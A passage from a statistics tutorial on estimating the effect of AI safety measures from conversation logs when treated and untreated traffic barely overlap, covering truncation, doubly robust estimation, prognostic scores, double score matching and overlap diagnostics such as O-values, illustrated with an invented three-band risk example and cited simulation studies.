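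Truncation has replaced a large random error with a large bias, which is more dangerous because the margin of error does not reflect it. The choice of caps is also fairly arbitrary. In the school-meals example, the estimate without normalised weights was −1.50 with caps at 0.05 and 0.95, and −0.71 with caps at 0.1 and 0.9.

Dorn shows that truncation can give valid confidence intervals for the average effect if the analyst uses a doubly robust estimator and loosens the cap at a suitable rate as the sample grows. In simulations with very weak overlap, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 93.5% of the time with 10,000 cases and 95.3% of the time with 100,000. Dorn also reanalysed data on right heart catheterisation, a procedure for monitoring very ill patients. Dropping patients with scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 removed 18% of the sample and gave an estimated increase in mortality of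 5.8 percentage points. Keeping all patients and truncating gave an estimate of 6.1 points and raised the standard error only from 1.7 to 1.8.

This approach relies on the outcome model to make up for the truncated weights, so the model has to be accurate where overlap is weakest. In the invented example, the true score is 0.999 and the cap is 0.975, so the first factor in the bias formula is (0.999 − 0.975)/(1 − 0.975) = 0.96. The estimate for the high band therefore includes 96% of the outcome model's error in that band.

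### Why double robustness does not restore a missing comparison

If every high-band conversation is treated, the true score is 1 and the factor becomes (1 − 0.975)/(1 − 0.975) = 1. The factor equals 1 for any cap below 1, so all of the outcome model's error in the high band passes into the estimate. The doubly robust correction uses prediction errors among untreated conversations, and this band has no untreated conversations, so the estimate there is the outcome model's uncorrected prediction.

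An analyst could number the bands 1, 2 and 3 and fit a curve through the two known harm rates without the measure, 0.01% and 0.50%. A straight line predicts a rate of 0.99% in the high band, or 396 harms, which implies that the measure caused 404 harms there. A logistic curve predicts about 20%, which implies that the measure prevented about 7,300. Both curves match the two known rates exactly, so the correction term is zero for both, and the analyst can't use the logs to choose between them.

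Real data can produce disagreements on this scale. Karim applied eight estimators to a well-known dataset that compares participants in a job-training programme with a sample of the general population, whom they barely resemble. The estimated effect on annual earnings ranged from −$819 to −$14,629, and the six doubly robust estimates ranged from −$833 to −$5,644. On a dataset about weight gain after quitting smoking, where overlap was good, the six doubly robust estimates lay between 3.32 and 3.39 kg.

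Even when some comparisons exist, double robustness is a large-sample guarantee that may give little protection in practice. Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, simulated 10,000 datasets of 500 people for each of several scenarios, with a true effect of 1. They measured the typical error of each method by its root mean squared error, which counts both bias and random variation. The results below are for poor overlap with about 10% of people treated:

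| Method | Models | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | Correct | 0.51 |
| Weighting alone | Correct | 2.00 |
| Doubly robust | Both correct | 2.31 |
| Doubly robust | Only the outcome model correct | 0.89 |
| Doubly robust | Only the propensity model correct | 4.06 |
| Outcome model alone | Wrong | 1.13 |

In theory, the doubly robust estimator needs only one of its two models to be correct. Here, a correct propensity model combined with a wrong outcome model gave a typical error of four times the true effect, far worse than using the wrong outcome model alone. The correct propensity model produced extreme weights, which multiplied the outcome model's errors. An operator that knows its trigger rule exactly is in a similar position, because its propensity scores are correct but its outcome model may well be wrong.

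### Simulations with shrinking overlap

Zhou and colleagues tested weighting under good, moderate and poor overlap, using both correct and misspecified propensity models and 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting. In one set of simulations with 2,000 people and a correct propensity model, the typical error of ordinary inverse probability weighting rose from 0.08 under good overlap to 0.31 under moderate and 0.53 under poor overlap, against a true effect of 1.17. The share of 95% intervals that contained the true effect fell from 94% to 84% to 74%. Under poor overlap, the reported standard error averaged 0.36, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.52.

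When overlap was poor, leaving a squared term out of the propensity model produced a bias of −32%, but the intervals were so wide that 92% of them still contained the true value. Leaving out a strong confounder instead badly biased every method tested, including several designed for poor overlap.

Aurensanz-Crespo and colleagues studied binary outcomes such as harm or no harm. They compared an outcome model alone, weighting, matching that keeps every case, and targeted maximum likelihood, which is doubly robust. They measured overlap as the area shared by the treated and untreated groups' distributions of propensity scores, so 100% means identical distributions. Their first stage combined five levels of overlap from 80% down to 20%, three effect sizes, and three sample sizes (100, 500 and 1,000) into 45 scenarios. Half the people received the treatment.

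Bias in the estimated average effect was generally low above 50% overlap and grew quickly below it. At low overlap, the intervals from all four methods contained the true effect much too rarely. When the treatment effect was strong, the outcome model was already biased at 65% overlap.

The outcome model did much better for the effect on the treated. It had the lowest bias of the four methods, and in the larger samples its intervals performed well at every level of overlap. This is probably because the simulated risk without treatment followed a logistic curve, the same shape the model fitted, so the model could safely extrapolate to the treated group. The risk with treatment had a jump that the model could not reproduce, which would explain the bias in the average effect. An operator does not know whether its missing harm rate follows the shape its model assumes, so it cannot count on similar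 results.

The second stage of the study covered 36 settings, which kept overlap at about 60% but varied the share treated, the outcome rate and the sample size. Weighting and targeted maximum likelihood estimated the average effect best in most settings, while the outcome model was generally best for the effect on the treated. When the sample size was 100 and the outcome rate was roughly 3% to 7%, between 8.5% and 15.7% of samples had no events in one of the two groups, and no method could produce a valid estimate from those samples. Harm is even rarer in the invented example, and the 40 escaped conversations are less than half the size of the study's smallest sample.

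The lowest overlap in the study was 20%. By the same measure, the invented log's overlap is about 3%, because only the middle band allows a real comparison, and it holds 43% of the treated conversations but just 3% of the untreated ones.

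## Prognostic scores and when they restore a comparison

Propensity scores separate conversations by everything that affects whether they receive the measure, including facts that have nothing to do with harm. If an operator launches a measure in one country before another, country alone determines which conversations receive it, so every propensity score is 1 or 0. But conversations in the two countries may be equally dangerous, and then it makes sense to compare them. A prognostic score allows this comparison because it groups conversations by how likely they would be to lead to harm without the measure.

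### Why equal scores are enough

The formal definition comes from Hansen (2008), in *The prognostic analogue of the propensity score*. A prognostic score, written ψ(X), is any summary of the covariates for which:

Y(0) is independent of X, given ψ(X)

Once we know the score, the covariates carry no further information about the harm that would follow without the measure. For a yes-or-no outcome, the harm rate without the measure, m(X), meets this definition, because a single probability describes everything about such an outcome. Epidemiologists call it a disease risk score. (The operator's own risk score is a different number, which may or may not track the true harm rate.)

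Nguyen and Debray (2019), in *The use of prognostic scores for causal inference with general treatment regimes*, go through Hansen's proof that the score removes confounding. For a yes-or-no outcome with ψ = m(X), the argument takes three lines:

P(Y(0)=1 | A=1, ψ) = E[ P(Y(0)=1 | A=1, X) | A=1, ψ ]

= E[ P(Y(0)=1 | X) | A=1, ψ ]

= ψ

The first line averages over all the kinds of treated conversation that share a score. The second drops A=1 from the inner probability, which we can do if there is no hidden confounding. The inner probability is then m(X), which is the score itself. The same steps with A=0 also give ψ. So treated and untreated conversations with equal scores would have had the same harm rate without the measure, and the untreated ones reveal that rate:

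effect on the treated = average over treated conversations of { E[Y | A=1, ψ] − E[Y | A=0, ψ] }

This formula requires some untreated traffic at every score that occurs among the treated, but that traffic can come from a different country or type of account. The share of conversations treated at a given score is the average of e(X) over all conversations with that score, so it is below 1 if any kind of conversation with that score sometimes goes untreated.

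### A measure launched in one region

In a second invented example, an operator applies a measure to all 20,000 conversations in region A and to none of the 20,000 in region B. In region A, 60 conversations lead to harm, compared with 100 in region B. The two regions' conversations are equally risky, and region affects harm only through the measure.

The propensity score is 1 in region A and 0 in region B, so an analyst who weights by it has to divide by zero. The prognostic score is 0.50% in both regions, which makes region B a valid comparison:

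effect on the treated = 60/20,000 − 100/20,000 = 0.30% − 0.50% = −0.20 percentage points

The measure prevented about 40 harms. The 95% interval for the effect runs from roughly −0.32 to −0.08 points.

That interval depends on the assumption that region does not matter. The log contains no untreated conversations from region A, so the operator cannot use it to check whether region A's harm rate without the measure would have been 0.50%. If the true rate was 0.35%, the measure prevented 10 harms instead of 40. If it was 0.25%, the measure caused 10 harms. The operator needs some other reason to think the regions are alike, such as similar harm rates in earlier logs.

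An analyst who accepts this assumption could also leave region out of the propensity model. Every propensity score would then be 0.5, because half of all conversations were treated, and weighting would give the same answer of −0.20 points. The assumption that region is irrelevant to harm makes the comparison possible, and the analyst can apply it through either score.

### What the average effect needs

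The effect in region A, where the operator used the measure, is −0.20 points. The average effect also depends on how well the measure would work in region B. The prognostic score does not determine this, because it describes only Y(0). The measure can have different effects on two conversations that would be equally dangerous without it.

Suppose the measure is a helpline banner shown only in region A, and the helpline is open all night in region A but closes at 6 pm in region B. Region is then an effect modifier, a covariate that changes how much the measure helps. Nguyen and Debray show that estimating the average effect requires comparing conversations that match on both the prognostic score and the effect modifiers, with treated and untreated traffic at every combination. Here no region has both treated and untreated traffic, so the average effect is not identified. The effect on the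 treated is still identified, because it depends only on how the measure worked in region A.

If the effect were the same for all traffic, the analyst could measure it wherever comparisons exist and apply it everywhere. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) points out that estimating the average effect would then require overlap in only part of the population. But a constant effect is hard to believe when harm is rare. In the main invented example, the measure lowered the harm rate in the middle band by 0.20 percentage points. It cannot lower the rate by that much in the low band, where the rate without the measure is only 0.01%.

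### When the trigger is a forecast of harm

Safety measures usually depend on a risk score that the operator designed to predict harm. Suppose the harm rate without the measure rises steadily with the risk score, and every conversation at or above a threshold receives the measure. Every treated conversation then has a higher prognostic score than every untreated one. Replacing the risk score with the prognostic score leaves the conversations in the same order, so the two groups still don't overlap.

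The main example has three bands, with these scores:

| Risk band | Propensity score | Prognostic score | Share of treated traffic | Share of untreated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.01% | 0% | 96.8% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.50% | 42.9% | 3.2% |
| High | 1 | q | 57.1% | 0% |

The prognostic score of the high band is q, its unobserved harm rate without the measure. Untreated traffic with the same score exists only if q equals 0.01% or 0.50%. Even if q were 0.50%, these conversations would be no more dangerous than those in the middle band, and the measure would have raised the number of harms among them from 200 to 800. The operator would need to know q to check whether the scores match, and it would then not need the comparison.

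Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, put a number on how much a score helps. For a score that takes a few separate values, their "overlap divergence" is:

overlap divergence = sum over scores of (share of treated traffic)² / (share of untreated traffic)

The divergence equals 1 when the treated and untreated groups have identical distributions, and it is infinite when some treated traffic has no untreated counterpart. In the two-region example, switching from the propensity score to the prognostic score lowers it from infinity to 1. In the main example, switching scores makes no difference. The divergence is infinite with either one, and it would be about 7,600 with either one if random time-outs had left 40 high-band conversations untreated. Clivio and colleagues show that when the divergence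 is large, any well-behaved estimator has a large variance, provided that the covariates don't fully determine the outcomes.

They also prove a result for normally distributed covariates, where treatment depends on one weighted sum of the covariates and the outcome depends on another. A continuous family of summaries runs from the propensity score to the prognostic score. All of them remove confounding, and overlap never gets worse towards the prognostic end. The prognostic score improves overlap less when the forecast of harm is more like the treatment rule, and not at all when the two sums are the same. An operator that trains a classifier to predict harm and treats everything above a threshold is trying to make the two sums the same.

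### Which gaps the score can close

A prognostic score can restore overlap if whatever caused the lack of overlap affects harm only through the measure. This may be true of a launch staged by region, a banner that only the newer version of an app can display, or a retrained classifier, such as Anthropic's biology classifier. The classifier's version can be left out of the prognostic score if it affects harm only by determining who receives the measure, and if the date has no separate effect on harm.

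A prognostic score can't restore overlap when the overlap is missing because the treated traffic is more dangerous. This happens when the measure is applied above a threshold on a good risk score, or when a reviewer applies it to conversations that seem alarming. Exempting vetted security professionals creates a similar problem, since their alarming questions probably lead to harm less often than other people's.

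A prognostic score can restore part of the comparison when the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 of the 40,000 high-band conversations are crime fiction that only looks dangerous, and that 0.50% of them would lead to harm without the measure. They then have counterparts in the middle band, so the operator could estimate the measure's effect on them. But the operator would have to assume that high-scoring fiction is no riskier than middle-band traffic, and the log can't confirm this because it contains no untreated high-scoring fiction. A more accurate classifier would also produce fewer such cases.

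### Fitting the score on untreated traffic

Operators often know the propensity score exactly, but they must estimate the prognostic score. The usual estimate is m̂(X), the prediction of an outcome model fitted to untreated conversations. Nguyen and Debray stress that the model should use only untreated conversations, because outcomes under treatment reflect Y(1).

Some analysts instead fit one model to all the traffic, include treatment as a covariate, and set treatment to zero when they calculate the scores. This uses more data, but errors in the model can carry the treatment effect into the score. In the main example, a logistic model with a separate term for each band and one for treatment would estimate the measure's effect from the middle band, where the measure cut the odds of harm by about 40%. Applying that effect to the high band's 2.00% rate with the measure would give a rate without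 it of about 3.3%. The score would then contain an assumption about how well the measure works in the high band, which is what the operator wanted to find out.

Fitting the score to untreated traffic alone can cause overfitting. Suppose the true harm rate in some country is 0.50% without the measure, but by chance 10 of its 1,000 untreated conversations lead to harm instead of the expected 5. A flexible model gives everyone in that country a score of 1.0%. This matches the untreated outcomes because the model was fitted to them, but the treated conversations had a risk of only 0.50% even without the measure. The comparison therefore overstates the measure's benefit by half a percentage point. In a country with unusually few untreated harms, the error goes the other way, so the measure seems to help traffic with high scores and hurt traffic with low scores.

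Analysts can reduce overfitting by scoring each conversation with a model that was not fitted to that conversation's outcome. *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons* (Cerqua, 2026) divides the untreated cases into three parts and scores each part with a model fitted to the other two. Analysts can also fit the model on logs from before the measure existed.

Aikens, Greaves and Baiocchi (2019), in *Using the Prognostic Score to Reduce Heterogeneity in Observational Studies*, fit the prognostic score on untreated cases that they leave out of the final comparison. Random selection could pick cases that look nothing like the treated group, so Aikens and colleagues first match each treated case to two similar untreated ones. They use one of each pair, chosen at random, to fit the score and keep the other for comparison. They then match the remaining cases on both the propensity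 score and the prognostic score. In their simulations this improved the estimates and made the conclusions less sensitive to hidden confounding. A hidden trait can bias the estimate less when the matched cases have similar prospects, because their outcomes differ less.

This method works best when there are many untreated cases near the treated ones. In the main example, 70,000 treated conversations would need 140,000 untreated matches if each match could be used only once. The middle band has 30,000 untreated conversations, so at least 110,000 matches would have to come from the low band, where harm is 50 times rarer.

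### Extrapolation that looks like overlap

A model fitted to untreated traffic will produce a score for any conversation, including kinds absent from that traffic. Nguyen and Debray note that the method relies on those predictions being accurate for the treated group. In the high band, the predictions depend entirely on the shape chosen for the model, which is why a straight line gave 0.99% and a logistic curve gave about 20%.

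Models built from decision trees sort cases into groups and predict the average of each group, so they typically give cases beyond the edge of the data the same prediction as cases at the edge. Such a model would score the whole high band at 0.50%, the same as the middle band. A plot of the scores would then show untreated conversations at every score found among the treated. The operator would wrongly conclude that the measure caused 540 harms, the same estimate as from matching on the nearest propensity score.

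Cerqua derives an exact formula for this kind of error:

estimate − true effect = (difference in average score) + (difference in average forecast error)

Both differences are between the treated group and its matched or weighted comparison group, and the forecast error is Y(0) minus the fitted score. In the decision-tree example, the average scores match perfectly, so the first term is zero. If q is 3%, the forecasts for the 40,000 high-band conversations are 2.5 points too low, which averages to an error of 1.43 points over the 70,000 treated conversations. The operator therefore reports an effect of +0.77 points when the true effect is −0.66.

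Forecast errors common to both groups cancel. If a news event doubled the harm rate for everyone in the middle band, the untreated half would show the increase as clearly as the treated half would have without the measure. The forecasts can so be poor on average without ruining the estimate, as long as they are equally poor for both groups. The operator cannot check this directly because Y(0) is missing for the treated group.

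### Too few harms to fit a model

Rare outcomes make the prognostic score hard to estimate even where untreated traffic exists. The main example has 930,000 untreated conversations but only 240 untreated harms, 150 of them in the middle band. Dividing that band into 20 equal groups by country and account type would leave an average of 7.5 harms per group, so chance alone would often shift a group's harm rate by more than a third. If the operator needed to fit a propensity model, the same log would provide 70,000 treated conversations.

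Errors in the outcome labels make this worse. The labeller from the earlier example, which has a 1% false positive rate, would flag about 9,500 harms in the untreated traffic, of which 216 would be real. A prognostic score fitted to those labels would mostly predict the labeller's mistakes. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the score might still look accurate on held-out data.

### Evidence from simulations

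Medical researchers have compared the two scores mainly in settings where overlap is poor but not absent. Wyss, Ellis and colleagues, in *Matching on the Disease Risk Score in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, simulated people with 100 covariates, of whom about 30% received a treatment and about 30% had the outcome. They fitted the prognostic score to a separate group of 10,000 untreated people. They then paired each treated person with an untreated one whose score was very close, and dropped anyone without a close match. The table shows their results when the treatment had the same effect on everyone:

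| Influence of covariates | People | Matched on propensity score | Matched on prognostic score | Standard error (propensity) | Standard error (prognostic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10,000 | 96.5% | 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Mild | 1,000 | 86.1% | 99.4% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Moderate | 10,000 | 82.1% | 99.9% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 72.2% | 99.4% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Strong | 10,000 | 63.0% | 99.8% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
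| Strong | 1,000 | 54.5% | 99.3% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Both methods had almost no bias in these settings. When the effect varied between people, propensity matching had a bias of 0.05 in the smaller sample, compared with 0.01 for prognostic matching, because propensity matching dropped people who would have responded differently from those it kept.

These conditions favored the prognostic score. Wyss and colleagues specified both models correctly, recorded every confounder, and used an outcome that was common. Their covariates also produced confounding in both directions, which probably kept the two scores from rising and falling together. The scores do rise and fall together when the safety measure is applied according to a threshold on forecast harm.

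Wyss and colleagues also compared two anticoagulants, dabigatran and warfarin, in US Medicare records. With a 20% sample, nearly every dabigatran patient had a match on either score, and the estimated hazard ratios for stroke or death were 0.88 and 0.87, where a ratio below 1 favours dabigatran. With a 1% sample, 92.0% had a match on the propensity score (standard error 0.19) and 98.5% had one on the prognostic score (standard error 0.16).

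The choice of covariates affected the estimates far more than the choice of score. With 37 covariates instead of 237, the two hazard ratios in the larger sample were 0.75 and 0.73, which made dabigatran look much better than it did in clinical trials. Finding more matches would not remove differences in unrecorded confounders, which Wyss and colleagues warn may exist when two groups differ strongly on recorded ones.

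Clivio and colleagues tested what happens when the outcome model is wrong. They simulated 500 people with 1,000 covariates, only 20 of which mattered, and set the true effect to zero. The forecast of the outcome and the rule for treatment had a correlation of 0.75, which is closer to the situation in safety logs. A model that selects a few covariates suited these data, while one that spreads its weight over all 1,000 did not. The table shows the typical error of a weighted estimate when overlap was poor, the covariates strongly affected the outcome, and the propensity model was of the suitable type:

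| Summary used for weighting | Suitable outcome model | Unsuitable outcome model |
|---|---|---|
| All covariates | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Propensity score | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| Midway between the two scores | 0.96 | 3.27 |
| Prognostic score | 0.96 | 4.46 |

The prognostic score cut the error by almost three quarters compared with using all the covariates when the outcome model was suitable, but it was the worst choice in the table when the model was unsuitable. An operator with 240 harms to fit a model to runs a serious risk of ending up with an unsuitable one. The result also shows that the score can still reduce error when the forecast is fairly strongly linked to treatment.

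Medical researchers often recommend prognostic scores when few people receive a treatment, since there is then little data on treated people for fitting a propensity model. Hajage, Tubach and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of propensity scores in case of rare exposure*, simulated treatments that reached 1% to 10% of people, but tested only propensity methods. They knew of no study that had compared prognostic and propensity scores in this setting. In their reference case, 5% of people received a treatment that had no effect. With 10 events among the treated, matching had a bias of 0.051 on the log hazard ratio, and weighting for the effect on the treated had a bias of 0.026. With 30 events, these biases fell to 0.017 and 0.008.

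Later simulations did compare the scores. Prognostic scores gave less bias when under 10% of people received the treatment, especially if the covariates had nonlinear effects, but the advantage disappeared in small samples and when the effects were linear. In the main example, the shortage of events is among untreated conversations in the high band. The treated group is only 7% of conversations, but it includes 890 harms.

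Cerqua used real data on a US job-training programme from the 1970s, with a randomised trial as the benchmark. The trial found that training raised annual earnings by $1,794. Cerqua replaced the trial's control group with 15,992 people from a national survey and matched them to the 185 trainees. Matching on the prognostic score gave an estimate of $1,651, and matching on the propensity score gave $1,991. The trial's estimate had a standard error of $670, so the benchmark is too imprecise to show which method is better.

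The two comparison groups were quite different, however. Propensity matching left an average covariate difference of only 0.026 standard deviations between trainees and controls, compared with 0.522 for prognostic matching. But its effective sample size was 80 controls, compared with 324 for prognostic matching. Prognostic matching can pair people with dissimilar covariates, and whether that is acceptable depends on how accurate the forecast is.

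### Matching on both scores

Since either the propensity model or the prognostic model may be wrong, some analysts match on both scores at once, which is called double score matching. *Practical recommendations on double score matching for estimating causal effects*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, puts the two scores on a common scale and measures how far apart two people are on both together. If either model is correct, the matches remove confounding in large samples.

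Zhang and colleagues simulated groups of 3,000 people, using covariates modelled on a study of fibromyalgia patients. When the propensity and prognostic models were both correct, prognostic matching and double score matching had similar variance, and both had much less than propensity matching. When one model was wrong, matching on its score alone produced a large bias, while double score matching still performed well. They recommend leaving covariates that affect only treatment out of the propensity model, but keeping all covariates in the prognostic model in case some of the omitted ones do affect the outcome.

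Their outcomes were continuous and followed bell curves, so the results may not carry over to rare harms. Zhang and colleagues caution that with rare outcomes and many covariates, an automatic selection method may discard real confounders, which may remove the protection against a wrong model.

The method also seems to allow more overlap than either score alone. Zhang and colleagues accept a match if two people are close on at least one of the scores, and suggest that overlap in either score is sufficient, although they had not yet proved it. In the two-region example, region A's conversations could then match region B's on prognosis. But the matched conversations would differ completely on the propensity score, so avoiding confounding would depend entirely on the prognostic model. Their distance also uses the log-odds of the propensity score, which are infinite at 0 and 1, so an operator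 cannot calculate it from the true propensity scores in this example.

The 40,000 conversations in the high band of the main example almost certainly have no true counterparts on either score. If double score matching finds partners for them, either the fitted prognostic score is wrong or the analyst has allowed matches between conversations with very different scores.

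## Can a failure of overlap be detected?

Matching programs and outcome models produce estimates even for traffic that has no real counterparts, so an operator needs another way to find where overlap fails. The operator has an advantage over medical researchers because it can read its own trigger rule.

### Reading the trigger rule

If the rule is a fixed threshold, the operator knows without a statistical test that the failure of overlap is structural. A test could not establish this. Karim points out that a plot of estimated propensity scores describes the sample and the fitted model, while structural overlap depends on how people come to receive the treatment. In the data on quitting smoking, the fitted scores ran from 0.044 to 0.759 and the curves for quitters and non-quitters almost coincided, but Karim counts this only as evidence of good practical overlap. A plot showing poor overlap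 would also not prove that anyone's chance of treatment was exactly 0 or 1.

The system may not have followed the written rule, so the operator also needs the rollout records. These include the threshold and classifier version in force on each date, the exempt accounts, the app versions that could not display the measure, and what happened when the classifier failed to respond. The operator can use these records to work out which conversations should have received the measure, then check them against the log. In the high band of the invented example, any mismatch would be an untreated conversation, which the log otherwise lacks. But if the classifier times out mostly on long conversations, and long conversations are more dangerous, these untreated conversations are not a fair sample of the band.

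Records are less useful for detecting a failure of overlap when people make the decisions. If reviewers read flagged conversations and choose which accounts to restrict, no document records the probability that a reviewer would have let a particular conversation pass. The operator has to estimate that probability from the log, as medical researchers do.

### What a count of zero can show

Suppose an analyst has the invented log but not the rule. None of the 40,000 high-band conversations went untreated. If each had the same independent chance p of escaping treatment, the probability of seeing no escapes would be (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is compatible with the count at 95% confidence:

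(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/40,000 = 0.0075%

The log therefore rules out an escape rate of 0.1%, which would have left about 40 conversations untreated, but it is too short to distinguish a rate of 0.005% from zero. A longer log with no escapes would lower the upper limit on the escape rate, but never to zero.

The distinction hardly matters for estimating harm at this scale. With an escape rate of 0.0075%, the operator would need about 13 million high-band conversations to collect 1,000 untreated ones, and those 1,000 would include only about 30 harms if q, the missing harm rate, is 3%.

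The limit also applies only to the band as a whole. For a kind of conversation that appears only 400 times, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.75%. Escapes may also come in clusters, which would make the limit less reliable. If the classifier fails for one hour a year, hundreds of conversations go untreated in that hour, and a log from any other month contains no escapes.

### Why histograms mislead

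Analysts usually check overlap by fitting a propensity model and comparing histograms of the estimated scores for treated and untreated cases. Overlap seems good when the histograms cover the same range, but whether they do depends on the model. Suppose the analyst estimates the scores from country and account type, neither of which is related to risk, and leaves out the risk score. Every conversation then gets a propensity score near 7%, the histograms coincide, and the plot doesn't show that the high band lacks untreated conversations for comparison. If the analyst includes the risk score in a logistic model, the high band's propensity scores come close to 1 but can't reach it, because a logistic curve is always below 1. The plot would look much the same whether the rule treated every conversation in the band or left one in 100,000 untreated.

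*Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies* (Lei, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses two simulations to show that even a correctly specified model can mislead. In the first, 1,000 people with 50 covariates each had a 50% chance of treatment. The covariates differed slightly between the groups by chance, and logistic regression turned these differences into extreme propensity scores for some people, so overlap looked much worse than it was. In the second, there were 500 people and 1,000 covariates, ten of which affected treatment. A penalised regression, which shrinks coefficients to avoid overfitting, pulled the scores towards the middle, so overlap looked much better than it was.

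Some analysts instead test whether the treated and untreated groups have the same distribution of covariates. Lei and colleagues object that this is the wrong hypothesis, because it holds only if everyone has the same chance of treatment, as in a simple randomised experiment. A large sample in which propensity scores varied between 0.4 and 0.6 would fail the test, although overlap would be excellent.

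### O-values

Lei and colleagues summarise overlap with one number, the overlap slack O*. It is the largest O for which every propensity score satisfies:

O ≤ e(X) ≤ 1 − O

If O* is 0.1, every conversation has at least a 10% chance of receiving the measure and at least a 10% chance of not receiving it. If any kind of conversation always or never receives the measure, O* is 0. An O-value is an upper confidence limit on O*. At the 95% level, an O-value of 0.01 is strong evidence that some conversations have at most a 1% chance of receiving the measure, or at most a 1% chance of not receiving it. A large O-value is not evidence of good overlap, just as a large p-value does not prove a null hypothesis.

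Any classifier can produce an O-value. The analyst trains it on half the log to guess from the covariates whether a conversation received the measure, then measures its error rate on the other half. The best possible classifier always guesses the more likely answer, so for a conversation with covariates X it is wrong with probability e(X) or 1 − e(X), whichever is smaller. Neither is below O*, so no classifier can have a true error rate below O*. The observed error rate plus an allowance for chance is therefore an upper limit on O*. A poor classifier gives a higher, less informative, but still valid limit.

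In the invented log, the best classifier would predict "untreated" in the low band and "treated" in the high band. It would misclassify half the conversations in the middle band, for an error rate of 3% across all traffic. With 500,000 test conversations, the simplest formula adds 0.6 percentage points to that rate, giving an O-value of 3.6%, while the true slack is 0.

Lei and colleagues also give sharper versions, one of which compares the shares of treated and untreated cases with very high or very low classifier scores. The low band of scores holds 97% of the untreated traffic and none of the treated traffic, so the chance of treatment there must be tiny. The simple form of this version gives an O-value of about 0.06% for the same half of the log.

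That result comes from the low band, which is irrelevant to the effect on the treated. For that effect, Lei and colleagues bound only the chance of going untreated, and their simple formula gives 4.9%, which is far weaker than the 0.0075% from counting the high band directly. The count was more precise because the analyst already knew which group to examine, whereas the O-value must allow for a search over all possible cut-offs.

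Lei and colleagues applied the method to the job-training data. Using the trial's own control group, they detected no loss of efficiency from poor overlap. Using the 15,992 survey respondents as controls, they found an O-value of 0.0026, compared with a slack of 0.011 in a randomised experiment with groups of those sizes. They estimated that poor overlap reduced efficiency by 77% for the average effect and 36% for the effect on the treated. The true losses are probably larger, since an O-value is an upper limit.

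An O-value can also be used to check a propensity model. If the O-value is much smaller than the most extreme fitted scores imply, the model must be wrong.

The method assumes only that cases are independent draws from one population, and repeat users would violate even this. The assumption is too weak for any sample to show that overlap is good. A kind of conversation that occurs once in ten million may never appear in the log. If it always receives the measure, O* is 0, even when every other conversation has a 50% chance of receiving it.

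### A test that can reassure

*Testing Limited Overlap* (Ma, Sasaki and Wang, 2024) proposes a test whose null hypothesis is that overlap is limited enough to make the average of 1/e(X) infinite. The variance of a weighted estimate is then typically infinite too. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that the usual margins of error can be trusted. For the effect on the treated, the test uses 1/(1 − e(X)) instead, because scores near 1 cause the problem in that case.

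The test uses only the k scores closest to 1. It assumes that the share of traffic with 1 − e(X) below some small number t shrinks in proportion to t^(1/ξ) as t approaches 0. The tail index ξ measures how heavily scores pile up near 1. Halving t halves the share when ξ is 1, as when scores are evenly spread, and cuts it to a quarter when ξ is 0.5. The average of 1/(1 − e(X)) is finite if ξ is below 1 and infinite if ξ is 1 or more. In large samples, the relative sizes of the gaps between the k largest values of 1/(1 − e(X)) depend only on ξ, so the test can check whether the gaps fit better with ξ below 1 or with ξ of 1 or more.

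The assumption about the tail lets this test provide evidence of overlap when an O-value cannot. If the same pattern continues to the edge, the extreme scores in the sample give information about scores too rare to have appeared. A hidden group with a propensity score of exactly 1 would break the pattern, because its share would not shrink as t approached 0. The test therefore assumes that there is no structural failure, and the operator has to establish that another way, such as by reading the trigger rule.

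Ma and colleagues also assume that the relative error in the estimated scores shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, even for extreme scores, so that a chance of 0.001 is not mistaken for 0.002. They prove this for logit and probit models, if the model is correct and the covariates are not too heavy-tailed. But the error can shrink slowly. In simulations with 8,000 people and a ξ of 0.67, the largest relative error in any score still averaged more than 60%.

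Despite these errors, the test worked roughly as intended. When ξ was exactly 1, it wrongly rejected the null hypothesis in 4% to 9% of simulations, against a target of 5%. But it often failed to detect adequate overlap. With 8,000 people and a ξ of 0.67, it rejected the null about 15% of the time using 25 scores and just over half the time using 100. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence of inadequate overlap, and Ma and colleagues advise reporting results for a range of k.

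They tried the test on the 185 job trainees and 2,490 controls from another survey. It never rejected the null hypothesis for scores near 0, but it did for scores near 1 when they used 75 or more scores. This suggests that the usual margins of error are reliable for the effect on the treated but perhaps not for the average effect. Lei and colleagues estimated from the same groups that poor overlap reduced efficiency by 59% for the effect on the treated. This is compatible with the test result because a finite variance can still be large.

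In the extreme case of the invented log with random time-outs, the average of 1/(1 − e(X)) over the whole log is about 41 when 40 of the 40,000 high-band conversations escape the measure. This average is finite, so Ma and colleagues' null hypothesis is false, but the standard error over the top two bands was still about twice the effect. An operator that knows its rule can calculate the average directly and does not need the test. The test is more useful when reviewers decide who receives a measure.

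### Describing where overlap fails

A single number for the whole log doesn't show which traffic lacks comparisons. If there are only a few yes-or-no covariates, a table of treated and untreated counts is enough to find it. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) makes the same point about simple cases, but it focuses on treatments that vary continuously, such as doses, where there are always more possible values than rows of data. Safety logs have a similar problem when covariates are continuous or when many covariates are combined.

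Decision trees can search those combinations. A tree splits the data in two on one covariate, then splits each part again, looking for groups that differ in how often they received the treatment. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses* (2026) describes PoRT, an algorithm that fits a succession of such trees and reports any group whose chance of treatment falls below a chosen bound. It ignores groups below a minimum size, such as 1% of the sample, which would be 10,000 conversations in the invented log. A group of 8,000 that always received the measure would go unreported, even though it made up 11% of the treated traffic. An operator interested in the effect on the treated should instead set the minimum size as a share of the treated traffic.

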